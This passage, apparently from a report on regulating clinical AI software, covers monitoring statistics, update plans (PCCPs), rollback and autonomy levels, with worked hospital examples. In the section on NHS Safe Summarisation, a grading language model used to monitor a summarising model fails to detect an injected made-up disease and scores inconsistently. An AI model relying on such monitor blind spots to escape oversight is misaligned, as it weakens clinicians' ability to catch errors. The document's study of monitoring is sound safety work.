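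A hospital can measure how well staff review the tool's outputs by adding a few test films to the normal list, each showing a known collapse that the tool has not flagged. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The hospital should tell radiologists that it uses test films, and it must make sure none of them affects a real patient's care. The films take some time to read and may lose the hospital some goodwill.

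### From baseline to action

A monitoring rule needs a baseline, a threshold and an action, all agreed before deployment.

The group of hospitals that reads 100,000 films a year might take the X-ray tool's tested sensitivity of 90% as its baseline. At 85%, the tool would miss 300 collapses a year instead of 200, which the group's radiologists and emergency doctors decide is too many. The group then checks the tool against each batch of 252 confirmed collapses. It should miss about 25 of them at 90% sensitivity and about 38 at 85%. If it misses 34 or more, the group tells the clinical safety officer the same day and stops using the tool to sort the reading list until she knows the cause.

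The group needs about 252 cases because chance can make a good tool look bad or a bad one look good. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and it wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real fall to 85%. The standard formula is:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

$p_0$ is the baseline sensitivity of 0.90, and $p_1$ is the lower sensitivity of 0.85. $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test for a fall in sensitivity, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each sensitivity. The top of the fraction is 0.794. Dividing it by the difference of 0.05 gives 15.9, and squaring that gives about 252 collapsed lungs. At 2% prevalence, the group needs about 12,600 X-rays to find that many.

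The difference between the two sensitivities has by far the largest effect on the answer:

| Fall from 90% to | Confirmed collapses needed | X-rays needed | Time for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | About 3,450 | Under two weeks |
| 85% | 252 | About 12,600 | Under seven weeks |
| 88% | About 1,470 | About 73,500 | Nearly nine months |
| 89.5% | About 22,600 | About 1.13 million | Over 11 years |

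A single hospital with 1,000 films a month would need more than a year to detect the fall to 85%. In both the hospital and the group, the tool will have missed about 13 more patients than expected by the time 252 collapses have occurred. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of not detecting the fall.

The formula treats the 90% baseline as exact. If the group instead compares two periods of use, both rates are subject to chance, so the group needs about 540 collapses in each period.

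### Checking subgroups and checking often

Suppose a tenth of collapses appear on films from portable machines, and the tool's sensitivity on those films drops from 90% to 60%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 87%, and the group would need about 33,500 films to detect that change. If the group tested the portable films separately, it could detect the drop with about 13 collapses on those films, which it would find among roughly 6,500 films of all kinds.

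But the group would have to suspect portable machines and record which films came from them. DeepX, which makes the skin-lesion tool, has a similar concern about patients with darker skin. They appear rarely in UK data, so good overall results could hide poor results for them.

Each additional check brings another chance of a false alarm. If the group ran 12 independent tests a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one even if nothing had changed. If it tested ten subgroups every month at the same risk, it should expect about six false alarms a year. After investigating that many, staff may be slower to investigate the next alarm.

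The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each has a risk of about 0.4% but needs about 477 collapses instead of 252 to keep its 80% power. Dolin and colleagues recommend more efficient methods that control false alarms across many checks.

The group could also use a control chart called a CUSUM, which updates a running score after every confirmed case. In this example, a miss adds seven points and a catch subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. At 90% sensitivity, the average change is −0.2 points per case, so the score keeps returning towards zero. At 85%, the average change is +0.2, so the score tends to climb. The group uses simulations to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. A large fall in sensitivity can trigger the alarm within a few dozen cases, without waiting for a full batch. A lower alarm level would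 detect a fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

### Variation from week to week

A single threshold may not be enough, as the example of Octopath shows. This research-only software counts cells and other features on digitised slides of cancer tissue. In a workshop, MHRA and other participants considered a version with about 91% sensitivity, just above a limit of 90%, but notable variation from week to week. The Octopath team attributed the variation to changes in the patients.

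The published account gives no weekly figures, so chance could explain some of the week-to-week variation. If a laboratory had 50 positive cases a week and true sensitivity stayed at 91%, measured sensitivity would usually fall between about 83% and 99%. With 500 cases a week, the usual range would be about 88% to 94%, and chance alone would rarely explain larger swings. A tool whose true sensitivity alternated between 96% and 86% would still average 91%, but patients would be at greater risk in the 86% weeks.

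A hospital should therefore decide how large a change matters to patients before it tests for one. Dolin and colleagues build this decision into their test, which checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount that clinicians help to set. If the tolerance is two percentage points, a fall from 90% to 89.5% would not count as a failure, however much data the hospital collected. But a statistically uncertain rise in missed collapses may justify pausing the software if patients could die.

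According to the workshop material, Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a chemical stain supported a high proportion of these extra findings. A laboratory that monitored Octopath only by its agreement with pathologists would therefore record many correct findings as false alarms. The stain gives a better reference, but it costs money and requires more slides.

### Three ways that outcomes mislead

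**Outcomes arrive late.** A CT scan may confirm a collapsed lung within hours, but lung cancer may take months to confirm. Suppose the hospital group had to wait three months for final diagnoses. If sensitivity fell to 85% in early January, the group would find out in mid-May at the earliest, after about 38 extra misses. It could find out sooner by having experts read a sample of films every week, though that would take them away from other patients and they would sometimes be wrong. Changes in the inputs can also give an early warning if someone investigates them.

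**Most of the cases hospitals confirm are ones the tool flagged.** In the group's first year, the tool flags 1,800 of 2,000 collapses, a true sensitivity of 90%. Hospitals learn about half of the 200 misses, so they calculate a sensitivity of 94.7% from 1,800 catches and 100 misses. The next year, the tool's true sensitivity falls to 80%. Radiologists have also come to trust it more, and the hospitals learn about only a quarter of its misses. They count 1,600 catches and 100 misses, so the calculated sensitivity barely changes, to 94.1%, even though the number of undiscovered misses has tripled from 100 to 300.

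Random audits can correct for this by having experts read a random sample of unflagged films without seeing the tool's output. But only about one unflagged film in 440 shows a collapse, so the experts would have to read about 3,600 to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. At two minutes a film, that is 120 hours. Distinguishing 90% from 85% would take more than 400 hours.

The hospital can reduce this work by sampling more of the films that scored just below the threshold, where most misses probably are. It should still include some films with very low scores and weight the results to account for the uneven sampling. Searching records for patients who returned with a collapsed lung within a week takes less work, but it misses anyone who went to another hospital.

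**Successful treatment can make a correct warning look false.** Suppose an early-warning tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become dangerously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those 40 from becoming dangerously ill. Only 10 do, so 10% of the warnings appear correct instead of 40%. The hospital might switch off a useful tool because of that low figure. If the manufacturer retrained the model on these data, the model could learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

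The hospital could count a warning as correct whenever doctors gave treatment, but then unnecessary treatments would make the tool look more accurate. Withholding a random share of warnings and comparing the two groups of patients would be more reliable. In this example, though, 30 more patients would become dangerously ill for every 100 warnings withheld. That is acceptable only in an ethically approved trial, while there is real doubt about whether the tool helps. Collecting data in a shadow deployment puts nobody at extra risk, but the data become less useful as patients and treatments change.

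### The Epic sepsis model

Many US hospitals use Epic's electronic record system, and the company also supplied them with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct. It scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

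Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. That year, the FDA's guidance on decision support listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a medical device. Other researchers at Michigan reported in 2024 that the earlier model did much worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. If a doctor already suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the test can raise the model's score, but she learns little from an alert at that point.

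These results are too old to judge current sepsis software by. They are still a good reason to check a supplier's accuracy figures locally, because the problem became public only when outside researchers with access to patients' outcomes exposed it.

### Rare diseases

Eye2Gene, which is still at the research stage, uses retinal scans to predict which of 63 genes is causing a patient's inherited eye disease. Genetic testing is meant to confirm the answer, but it is inconclusive in over 40% of cases, so nobody can check the prediction for those patients.

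A clinic that sees 50 such patients a year and gets a conclusive genetic result for 30 would need more than eight years to collect 252 confirmed cases, and far longer to check any single gene. Twenty similar clinics could together collect that many in about five months, though differences between their scanners might complicate the comparison. Patients with conclusive results may also be easier for the software to assess, so findings from them may not apply to the rest.

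The performance limits proposed for Eye2Gene are wide. A separate model, used to determine whether a patient has an inherited retinal disease, was 93% accurate in testing. Its proposed lower limit is 70%, so errors could rise from 7 to 30 per 100 patients without breaching the limit. Workshop participants thought the plan was not developed enough.

They did support a simple feedback button in the software, with space for a comment and perhaps a link to the Yellow Card scheme, which clinicians and patients use to report safety problems to the MHRA. In a clinic with 30 confirmed cases a year, a specialist's comment that a prediction makes no sense may be the earliest warning of a problem.

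### When another model does the monitoring

Generative software produces too much text for clinicians to check it all, so manufacturers often use a second language model to grade the first. NHS England tested this approach with synthetic patient notes for Safe Summarisation. It introduced a made-up disease halfway through a four-week period and looked for a change on a control chart.

The chart initially showed no change. The summarising model had never seen the disease name but could infer its meaning from the surrounding text, and the grading model had never seen the name either. NHS England detected a change only after it removed the symptoms and other context from the notes, which also left less to summarise.

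The grading was also inconsistent. When NHS England ran the same notes through the system 500 times, scores for completeness varied widely. A small fall in the score might therefore reflect inconsistent grading more than worse summaries. NHS England had not calibrated the grading model against clinicians. It concluded that monitoring the inputs and getting quick feedback from users would be more effective. A hospital could still use a grading model to choose which notes a clinician should read, as long as the clinician also reads some chosen at random.

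### How much monitoring takes place?

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure appears to come from a 2024 *npj Digital Medicine* review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues. They examined the public records of 692 devices that the FDA authorised from 1995 to 2023, and found that 9% included a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

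The review is good evidence that hospitals can't easily see how manufacturers monitor their devices, but weaker evidence that 91% of manufacturers have no plan. A manufacturer may monitor its device without running a prospective study or describing its plans in a public summary, and US rules require it to investigate complaints in any case. The review also predates the FDA's draft lifecycle guidance of January 2025.

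Incident reports have different gaps. In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Only about 7% of the reports described problems with how people used the device, but those reports were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of problems with the device itself. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues studied the FDA's reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety.

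Hospitals and manufacturers can't calculate a failure rate from such reports, because they don't know how many patients the software assessed or how many failures went unreported. Missed diagnoses are especially easy to overlook. If the X-ray tool fails to flag a collapsed lung and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may record the error as the radiologist's and never mention the software.

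Even if MHRA received reports of all 200 misses expected in the group each year, it would learn little unless it also knew that there were 2,000 collapses. Reports are most useful for unexpected failures, such as a tool attaching its result to the wrong patient. A single report of that kind can justify stopping the software.

### Britain's surveillance rules

Great Britain strengthened its rules on medical device surveillance on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and system for every device, in proportion to its risk, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025). They have two days to report a serious public health threat and 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health. The limit for other serious incidents fell from 30 days to 15, according to Bevan Brittan's *Navigating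 the evolving UK medical device landscape* (2025). Manufacturers must also report trends and regularly summarise their findings.

These duties also cover Class I products. But TORTUS, whose own product is Class I, warns that monitoring in this class could be inconsistent because no approved body oversees it.

The rules also exempt devices that hospitals make for themselves, according to the MHRA's guide to the changes, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. Products that manufacturers stopped supplying before June 2025 remain under the older requirements. A hospital may keep using such software for years while its patients and equipment change.

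The new deadlines work best when someone can identify an incident and a date. MHRA acknowledges that the framework assumes discrete, detectable changes, but some AI may change continuously and be hard to observe. Manufacturers also lack clear advice on what to monitor, how often, and which changes should concern them. If the X-ray tool's performance falls from 90% to 85% over a year, no single day's results will look like an incident. MHRA plans to work on this problem in the next phase of its trial programme, and its *AI Airlock* lists post-market surveillance as a focus of that phase.

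### Getting the signal to someone who can act

A signal may reach someone who has no power to respond. An analyst might notice that the tool is missing more cases but be unable to switch it off, while the clinical safety officer who can may never see the analyst's chart. The monitoring plan should name someone to respond to each signal and a deputy for when that person is away.

| Signal | Who needs to know | What they can do first |
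|---|---|---|
| The hospital installs a new X-ray machine | Imaging manager and manufacturer | Keep its films out of the tool until someone has tested them |
| The tool suddenly flags twice as many films | On-call IT staff and clinical safety officer | Return the list to order of arrival and look for a fault |
| The tool misses 34 of 252 collapses | Clinical safety officer and manufacturer | Restrict or suspend the tool and ask whether other hospitals see the same |
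| A patient suffers serious harm | Clinical safety officer, manufacturer and MHRA | Make patients safe, keep the records and meet the legal deadline |

The hospital often knows about a change before the manufacturer does. For example, a laboratory might switch to a new tissue stain that makes Octopath less accurate, without thinking of it as a change to the software. The Octopath team proposed a protocol for checking the tool locally after such changes. Participants in its workshop did not settle who would be responsible if the manufacturer supplied the protocol and the hospital failed to follow it. The hospital and manufacturer should settle this in a contract, because otherwise each may wait for the other to act.

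Information also has to get back to the clinicians. If the manufacturer finds that the X-ray tool performs poorly on portable films, a radiologist on the night shift needs to see that on her screen, beside the affected films, because a notice in a manager's inbox won't help her. The radiologist who reported the first missed collapse should also hear what the investigation found, even if the cause was chance. Without a reply, she has little reason to spend five minutes reporting the next one.

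## How can the software be updated without weakening clinician control?

If the manufacturer updates the tool after the radiologist reports a missed collapse, the new version might catch the next one. But she has learned what mistakes to expect from the old version, and nobody in her hospital has seen the new one's mistakes yet. She may therefore be less able to check the tool after an update, even if it is more accurate.

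### Six responses to a signal

Suppose the X-ray tool's intended use covers portable machines, and monitoring shows that its sensitivity on their films has fallen from 90% to 60%. The manufacturer and the hospitals could respond in six ways.

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Leave the tool unchanged | A larger sample shows that the fall was due to chance |
| Correct it | A coding fault or wrong setting caused the fall, and the fix restores the authorised performance |
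| Restrict it | The tool still works well on other films, so hospitals can keep portable films out of it |
| Update it under a PCCP | Retraining would help, and an authorised plan covers it |
| Seek fresh assessment | Retraining would help, but it could significantly affect safety and no authorised plan covers it |
| Withdraw it | The tool does more harm than good, and no restriction would prevent this |

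Restricting the tool is usually the quickest response, but it can leave some patients undiagnosed. In the hospital group, about 200 collapses a year appear on portable films. The tool now flags 120 of them and misses 80. If radiologists confirm all 120 but find only 60% of the missed ones, they diagnose 168 patients. If they would find 90% of the 200 without the tool, they would diagnose 180, so the hospitals should restrict the tool. But if they find 85% of the collapses that the tool misses, they already diagnose 188, and restricting it would mean eight fewer diagnoses a year.

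A manufacturer shouldn't wait for a planned update when patients are in danger. In its account of a February 2026 workshop, MHRA notes that PCCPs are not generally a way to respond to device failures. Manufacturers should address acute safety problems through a field safety corrective action, the formal process for recalling, fixing or restricting devices already in use.

### What an FDA plan contains

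In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its application for the device. Congress provided for this in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, says section 3308 of that law added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

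The FDA's current guidance on PCCPs for AI devices dates from August 2025. It keeps the three parts that the agency set out in the previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release those changes. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
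- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

This guidance isn't binding. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a PCCP is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

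Under a PCCP, the FDA reviews the manufacturer's update method once and doesn't review each new version made under it. If the protocol contains a weak test, every later update may be easier to pass.

### A plan for retraining the X-ray tool

An entry in the X-ray tool's PCCP might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Modification | Retrain the model with more portable films, at most twice a year. The patients, users, setting, type of output and screen stay the same. |
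| Data | Use films from at least five hospitals, one of which supplies only test films. Two radiologists label each film independently, and a third settles disagreements. Keep all of a patient's films in the same set. |
| Acceptance criteria | On new test films, show with 95% confidence that sensitivity and specificity are each less than two percentage points below the original version's 90%. |
| Subgroups | Report results by machine type, sex, age group and hospital. Stop the update if measured sensitivity in any group is more than five points below the original version's. |
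| User notice | Tell hospitals 30 days before release. Show radiologists a short notice on the screen when they first use the new version. |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version ready to run for a year. Return to it if the tool flags more than 14% of films in a week, unless a change in patients explains the rise. |
| Impact assessment | The update should find more collapses on portable films. It might find fewer on fixed ones, so the test includes both. |

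The acceptance criterion requires a lot of data. If the new version's true sensitivity is exactly 90%, the manufacturer needs about 1,550 confirmed collapses for an 80% chance of passing the sensitivity test. The hospital group sees only 2,000 a year, so it couldn't supply enough new films for two updates in a year. A margin of five points would reduce the number needed to about 280, but a much worse version could then pass. A manufacturer that wants frequent updates has to find more data or accept more risk.

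The subgroup rule exists because retraining can improve results for one group of patients while worsening them for another. The makers of DeepX, the skin-lesion tool, asked whether poor results for patients with darker skin could trigger retraining under a PCCP. Workshop participants supported the idea in principle, but were wary of training on synthetic images to make up for the shortage of UK data, because this could amplify bias. They did not decide when data from other countries would be acceptable.

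### When does a change need fresh assessment?

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance. Retraining on X-rays from portable machines could be routine for a tool whose intended use already covers those machines. If the intended use covers only fixed machines, the same retraining would prepare the tool for a new use, and the manufacturer should seek a new assessment before offering the tool for that use.

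At the February workshop, participants tested a draft MHRA flowchart for judging whether a change is significant. It began with the product's intended purpose, then covered changes to the product and finally their impact. Participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be significant, and many thought the same about moving from professional to lay users. Adding training data from a population in which the manufacturer had already validated the product might not be significant. Requiring less confirmation from clinicians could change a device's risk even if its model stayed the same.

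According to MHRA, some participants thought that any retraining creates a new model, while others considered a retrained model an update if its architecture stayed the same and tests showed equal or better performance. The second view seems more practical, provided that the tests include the people who use the software.

A manufacturer might also try to write an intended purpose broad enough to cover later updates. Eye2Gene, the eye-disease software, covers 63 of roughly 300 genes linked to inherited retinal disease. Participants discussed listing all 300 in the intended purpose while labelling the product for 63, so that adding each later gene could count as a planned change. They broadly agreed that the label should reflect what the manufacturer has validated, and saw problems with a broad purpose that lacked supporting data. A broad purpose also makes a PCCP harder to approve, because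 the manufacturer has to predict how updates will affect many more kinds of patient and setting.

Even a simple improvement can be hard to classify. The makers of PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses images of bowel cancer tissue, improved the quality of their dataset and optimised the model. The new version performed better and kept the same intended purpose, decision logic and risk class, but the makers still lacked clear guidance on whether the change was significant. The MHRA acknowledges that the British framework is fragmented and dated, and that many manufacturers look to newer EU guidance instead.

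### NHS Safe Summarisation

NHS England's Safe Summarisation is the most detailed British test of a PCCP for generative software. The tool extracts relevant quotations from the notes of a patient's hospital stay, turns them into a structured summary and lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician can accept each section of the draft, send it for editing or have a clinician rewrite it from scratch.

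NHS England's plan allowed four categories of change:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Change the instructions so that the summary uses the right abbreviations |
| Reference data | Give the model an explanation of a new disease |
| Foundation model | Replace the language model with a newer one |
| Monitoring | Change the quality measures, or increase human checks during an audit |

Each category had defined triggers, evidence requirements and a red, amber or green status, and each required human sign-off. NHS England also used the same measures for surveillance and for deciding whether to release an update. For example, if it monitored the tool for invented statements and missing information, an update had to pass checks on both before release. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes surveillance as a way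 both to trigger changes and to evaluate them afterwards.

This makes it harder for a manufacturer to release an update based on a favourable test that it will never repeat. The drawback is that surveillance and release testing then miss the same kinds of error. The grading model that missed NHS England's made-up disease could also have passed an update that handled the disease badly.

NHS England tested the plan by replacing the commercial language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a later one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran the new model on two weeks of synthetic notes and compared its scores with the old model's. The new summaries were more complete and more concise, but less readable. The grading model marked some of them down for packing instructions too closely together or lacking clear headings.

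NHS England had set criteria for this test: no measure should become significantly worse, and completeness and groundedness (how far the notes support the summary) should improve significantly. The new model missed two of these criteria because readability became worse and groundedness did not significantly improve.

NHS England rightly presents the result as evidence that monitoring can detect a change of model. It also suggests that a PCCP might cover some such changes. But such a plan protects patients only if a failed criterion stops the release, even when the new model does well in other respects. Someone also has to decide whether a fuller summary is worth having if a tired doctor is more likely to skim it. Human sign-off is most useful for decisions like this, where the scores conflict.

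The gain in completeness is also uncertain, because NHS England thinks its measure of completeness is probably inadequate. It has developed an alternative with clinicians, who helped to produce 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the full notes and once from the summary, and the software compares the answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the question scores zero. A doctor who has to sign off an update can then see which facts the summary left out.

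All these tests used synthetic notes in a simulated environment. They show that a team can operate such a plan, but not that it would work with busy doctors in several hospitals.

### Why a new foundation model is different from a prompt edit

The workshop participants thought that a PCCP could often cover small prompt edits but usually not the replacement of the foundation model. However, small prompt edits don't always have small effects. When NHS England added a few sentences telling the model that it was a senior consultant, the summaries became more complete. Telling it to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable.

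A manufacturer that edits a prompt knows exactly what it changed and can change it back. A new foundation model, however, may respond differently to every instruction, including the safety instructions that the manufacturer refined on the old model. Another company made the changes to the model, mostly for other customers.

In NHS England's comparison of the two models, the newer one refuses fewer requests, so its summaries might include descriptions of overdoses or self-harm that the older one left out. The older model may have given more weight to quotations near the end of a long list. Both changes are probably improvements, but a doctor who had learned to look for missing early events might now be checking for the wrong kind of mistake.

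MHRA's programme report is less strict than the workshop. It says that changing a foundation model could be a major or minor event, depending partly on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way. Readability fell between the two Claude models even though they belong to the same family. A manufacturer should therefore run its full set of tests even for a change within a family.

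A manufacturer may not be able to keep the old model indefinitely, because suppliers retire models. If it waits for the supplier to announce a retirement date before preparing an update, it may have to choose between rushing the update and having no product.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a manufacturer approves an update if sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points from the previous version, and then releases five updates that each lose one point.

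| Version | Sensitivity | Change from previous version | Change from original | Misses per 2,000 collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – | 200 |
| Update 1 | 89% | −1 | −1 | 220 |
| Update 2 | 88% | −1 | −2 | 240 |
| Update 3 | 87% | −1 | −3 | 260 |
| Update 4 | 86% | −1 | −4 | 280 |
| Update 5 | 85% | −1 | −5 | 300 |

Each update passes when the manufacturer compares it with the previous version, but after all the updates the tool misses 100 more patients a year. If the manufacturer had compared each version with the original, it would have stopped the third update.

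The table assumes that the manufacturer knows the true sensitivity, but it would need about 5,700 confirmed collapses to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%. The hospital group would take nearly three years to record that many. Each loss would probably look like chance, so a manufacturer could make all five mistakes in good faith.

A fixed baseline has problems too. If the first update raised sensitivity to 95%, a later one could lose all that gain and still match the original. A fixed set of test films also becomes less representative as hospitals buy new machines. The workshop participants agreed that manufacturers may need to update their benchmark data, but were divided on whether a PCCP would remain valid afterwards.

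The manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the original version in working order. For each update, it can run the original, current and proposed versions on the same new films. This tests every update on recent films against a fixed standard, and the comparison with the current version guards against losing recent improvements.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under an FDA-authorised PCCP. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device and do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups, within a set margin. This is a good combination for a first update, but over several updates a subgroup's results could worsen slightly each time, because only the overall targets are fixed.

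### A new screen with the same model

An update can weaken the radiologist's review without changing the model. Suppose the X-ray tool used to leave unflagged films blank, and a new version marks them with a green tick. Radiologists find the screen clearer, but they read the ticked films less carefully, and the share of the tool's misses that they catch falls from 85% to 60%. The tool still misses 200 collapses a year, but the number of patients left undiagnosed rises from 30 to 80.

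With the old screen, 80 patients would have gone undiagnosed only if the tool's sensitivity had fallen to about 73%. A manufacturer would not release a model with that sensitivity, but it might release the green tick after checking only that the tick displays correctly.

Workshop participants warned that seemingly minor interface changes, such as a shifted decimal point, can affect safety. They also worried that repeated adjustments to wording or workflow could gradually reduce clinicians' independent judgement. The remedy is to test radiologists with the old and new screens, using films that include some of the tool's misses. Such a test takes time, so manufacturers could reserve it for changes to what users see when they decide whether to trust an output, and skip it for changes such as a new font on the login page.

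### Few manufacturers use PCCPs

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

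The researchers say low use may be a missed opportunity and that the barriers are still unknown. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally obtain authorisation, so inexperience is probably not the main barrier.

Timing may partly explain the 5.4% figure. The FDA had only draft guidance until December 2024, so many of these companies had to design their products without final guidance. A company must also be able to predict its updates before the device reaches the market, which is easier for planned retraining than for a fault that nobody has discovered. Some companies may make only small changes that don't need a new submission, and others may plan no updates. A PCCP would give these companies more paperwork with little benefit, so some of the other 94.6% may not need one.

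### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment can be exempt. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. The Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent and leaves changes mainly to notified bodies and manufacturers' quality systems. An update might therefore qualify for the AI Act's exemption and still need a notified body's approval under device law.

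The UK published draft regulations in 2026 that would give PCCPs a formal legal basis. MHRA's programme report, updated in July, calls them a draft, and on 13 July Templeman-Coleman still said the UK intended to introduce PCCPs. However, MHRA's case study report describes the draft as "now in place", which could suggest that it has become law. Manufacturers should check that the regulations are in force before relying on them.

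| | EU AI Act | UK draft regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted in 2024, but the high-risk duties won't apply to medical devices before August 2028 | Still a draft in mid-July 2026 |
| Planned changes | Can avoid a new assessment if the provider documented them in the first one | Would come under a formal PCCP |
| Products covered | High-risk AI systems | Devices that an approved body oversees |
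| Main gap | The required level of detail is unclear | Class I devices and general laboratory tests are outside the scheme |

The draft would not help Safe Summarisation, which NHS England intends to self-certify as a Class I device. This is logical in one sense, because Class I products have no outside assessment for a PCCP to replace. But it also means that their manufacturers can design their own tests and approve their own updates without anyone else reviewing the plan. Hospitals that buy such a product could ask for a PCCP in the contract.

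### Going back to an earlier version

An update is safer if the manufacturer can reverse it quickly. To do that, it needs the old model with its settings and prompts, and the old version must still work with the hospital's current systems. If an outside supplier has retired the foundation model, the manufacturer may be unable to restore the old version. In that case, it should have another tested version ready. Otherwise, the hospital will have to work without AI, with whatever staff it has kept for that purpose.

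Participants in the Eye2Gene discussions thought a PCCP could cover a planned rollback, for example after an update that lowers accuracy without endangering patients. NHS England also distinguished between suspending the tool locally, when the necessary fix affected only some users, and suspending it everywhere, when the fix affected the whole system.

Rolling back a faulty update protects future patients, but not those whose films it has already processed. Suppose a faulty update with 80% sensitivity runs across the hospital group for ten days. It processes about 2,740 films and misses about 11 collapses, twice as many as the old version would have missed. The hospitals should run the old version on the same films and ask radiologists to look again wherever the two versions' outputs differ. They can do this only if the log records which version produced each output.

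### Who hears about an update, and who can refuse it?

The FDA recommends that manufacturers publish a summary of the planned changes, testing methods, performance requirements and how they will inform users, as *Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains. A hospital can use the summary when choosing a product, but a radiologist on a night shift is unlikely to look it up.

In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 74% of the PCCPs reported a notification plan. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software itself, 30% on direct messages to users and 18% on release notes. Only about a quarter of all the PCCPs therefore reported a notice on the screen, where the people reading the films would be most likely to see it.

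The workshop participants preferred a full record of changes that clinicians could consult at any time, with alerts only for clinically relevant changes. If every change triggered an alert, a radiologist who used ten AI tools, each updated monthly, would get 120 alerts a year and soon stop reading them. The participants did not support silent updates, even within an approved PCCP.

A useful notice for the X-ray tool might be: "From Monday, the tool will find more collapses on portable films. It will also flag about one more film in every 100. It still misses about one collapse in ten." The radiologist can read this in ten seconds. It prepares her for the extra flags and reminds her that she still needs to read the unflagged films.

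None of the three parts of a PCCP lets the hospital veto an update. A radiologist can still override or stop the tool, but she usually can't keep the old version for herself. She shouldn't do so anyway, because it would confuse the next radiologist as much as changing a threshold in the middle of a shift.

The hospital is better placed to refuse an update, and it should negotiate the right to do so before it buys the software. It could ask for 30 days to run each new version in shadow deployment while staff continue to use the old one. In that time, the hospital group would process about 8,200 films. If the two versions gave different results on 3% of them, radiologists would need to review about 250 films, which would take roughly eight hours at two minutes each. They could then judge the update by the films where it would change their work.

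Manufacturers can reasonably object to giving hospitals an unlimited right to refuse updates. If 50 hospitals each kept a different version, the manufacturer would have to maintain all of them, and patients in some hospitals would go without known improvements. A contract could let a hospital postpone an ordinary update for a few months but not an urgent security or safety fix. A hospital that doesn't trust an urgent fix should still be able to switch the tool off.

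## What control remains when software acts without case-by-case review?

A hospital that can refuse an update or switch a tool off has some control over it even if nobody checks each output. A few services now rely on this kind of control alone. In the United States, a patient with diabetes can complete eye screening without a doctor looking at the images. One London hospital discharges patients whose moles the software classifies as harmless, without a dermatologist checking the result first.

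### Four degrees of autonomy

Software can inform a decision, act after a clinician approves, act unless someone stops it, or act with no case review at all.

| Degree | Example | Control over one patient's case | Control over the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a decision | A score for the risk of heart disease | The doctor decides and may ignore the score | The clinic can stop using the score |
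| Acts after approval | A drafted note that enters the record once a clinician has reviewed it | She can correct or reject the draft | The hospital can restrict or suspend the product |
| Acts unless stopped | A wearable defibrillator that sounds an alarm before giving a shock | The wearer can hold off the shock by pressing a button | The cardiologist sets the heart rates that trigger it and reviews its recordings |
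| Acts without case review | Screening for diabetic eye disease | No clinician checks the result before the patient gets it | The clinic sets limits, audits results and can stop screening |

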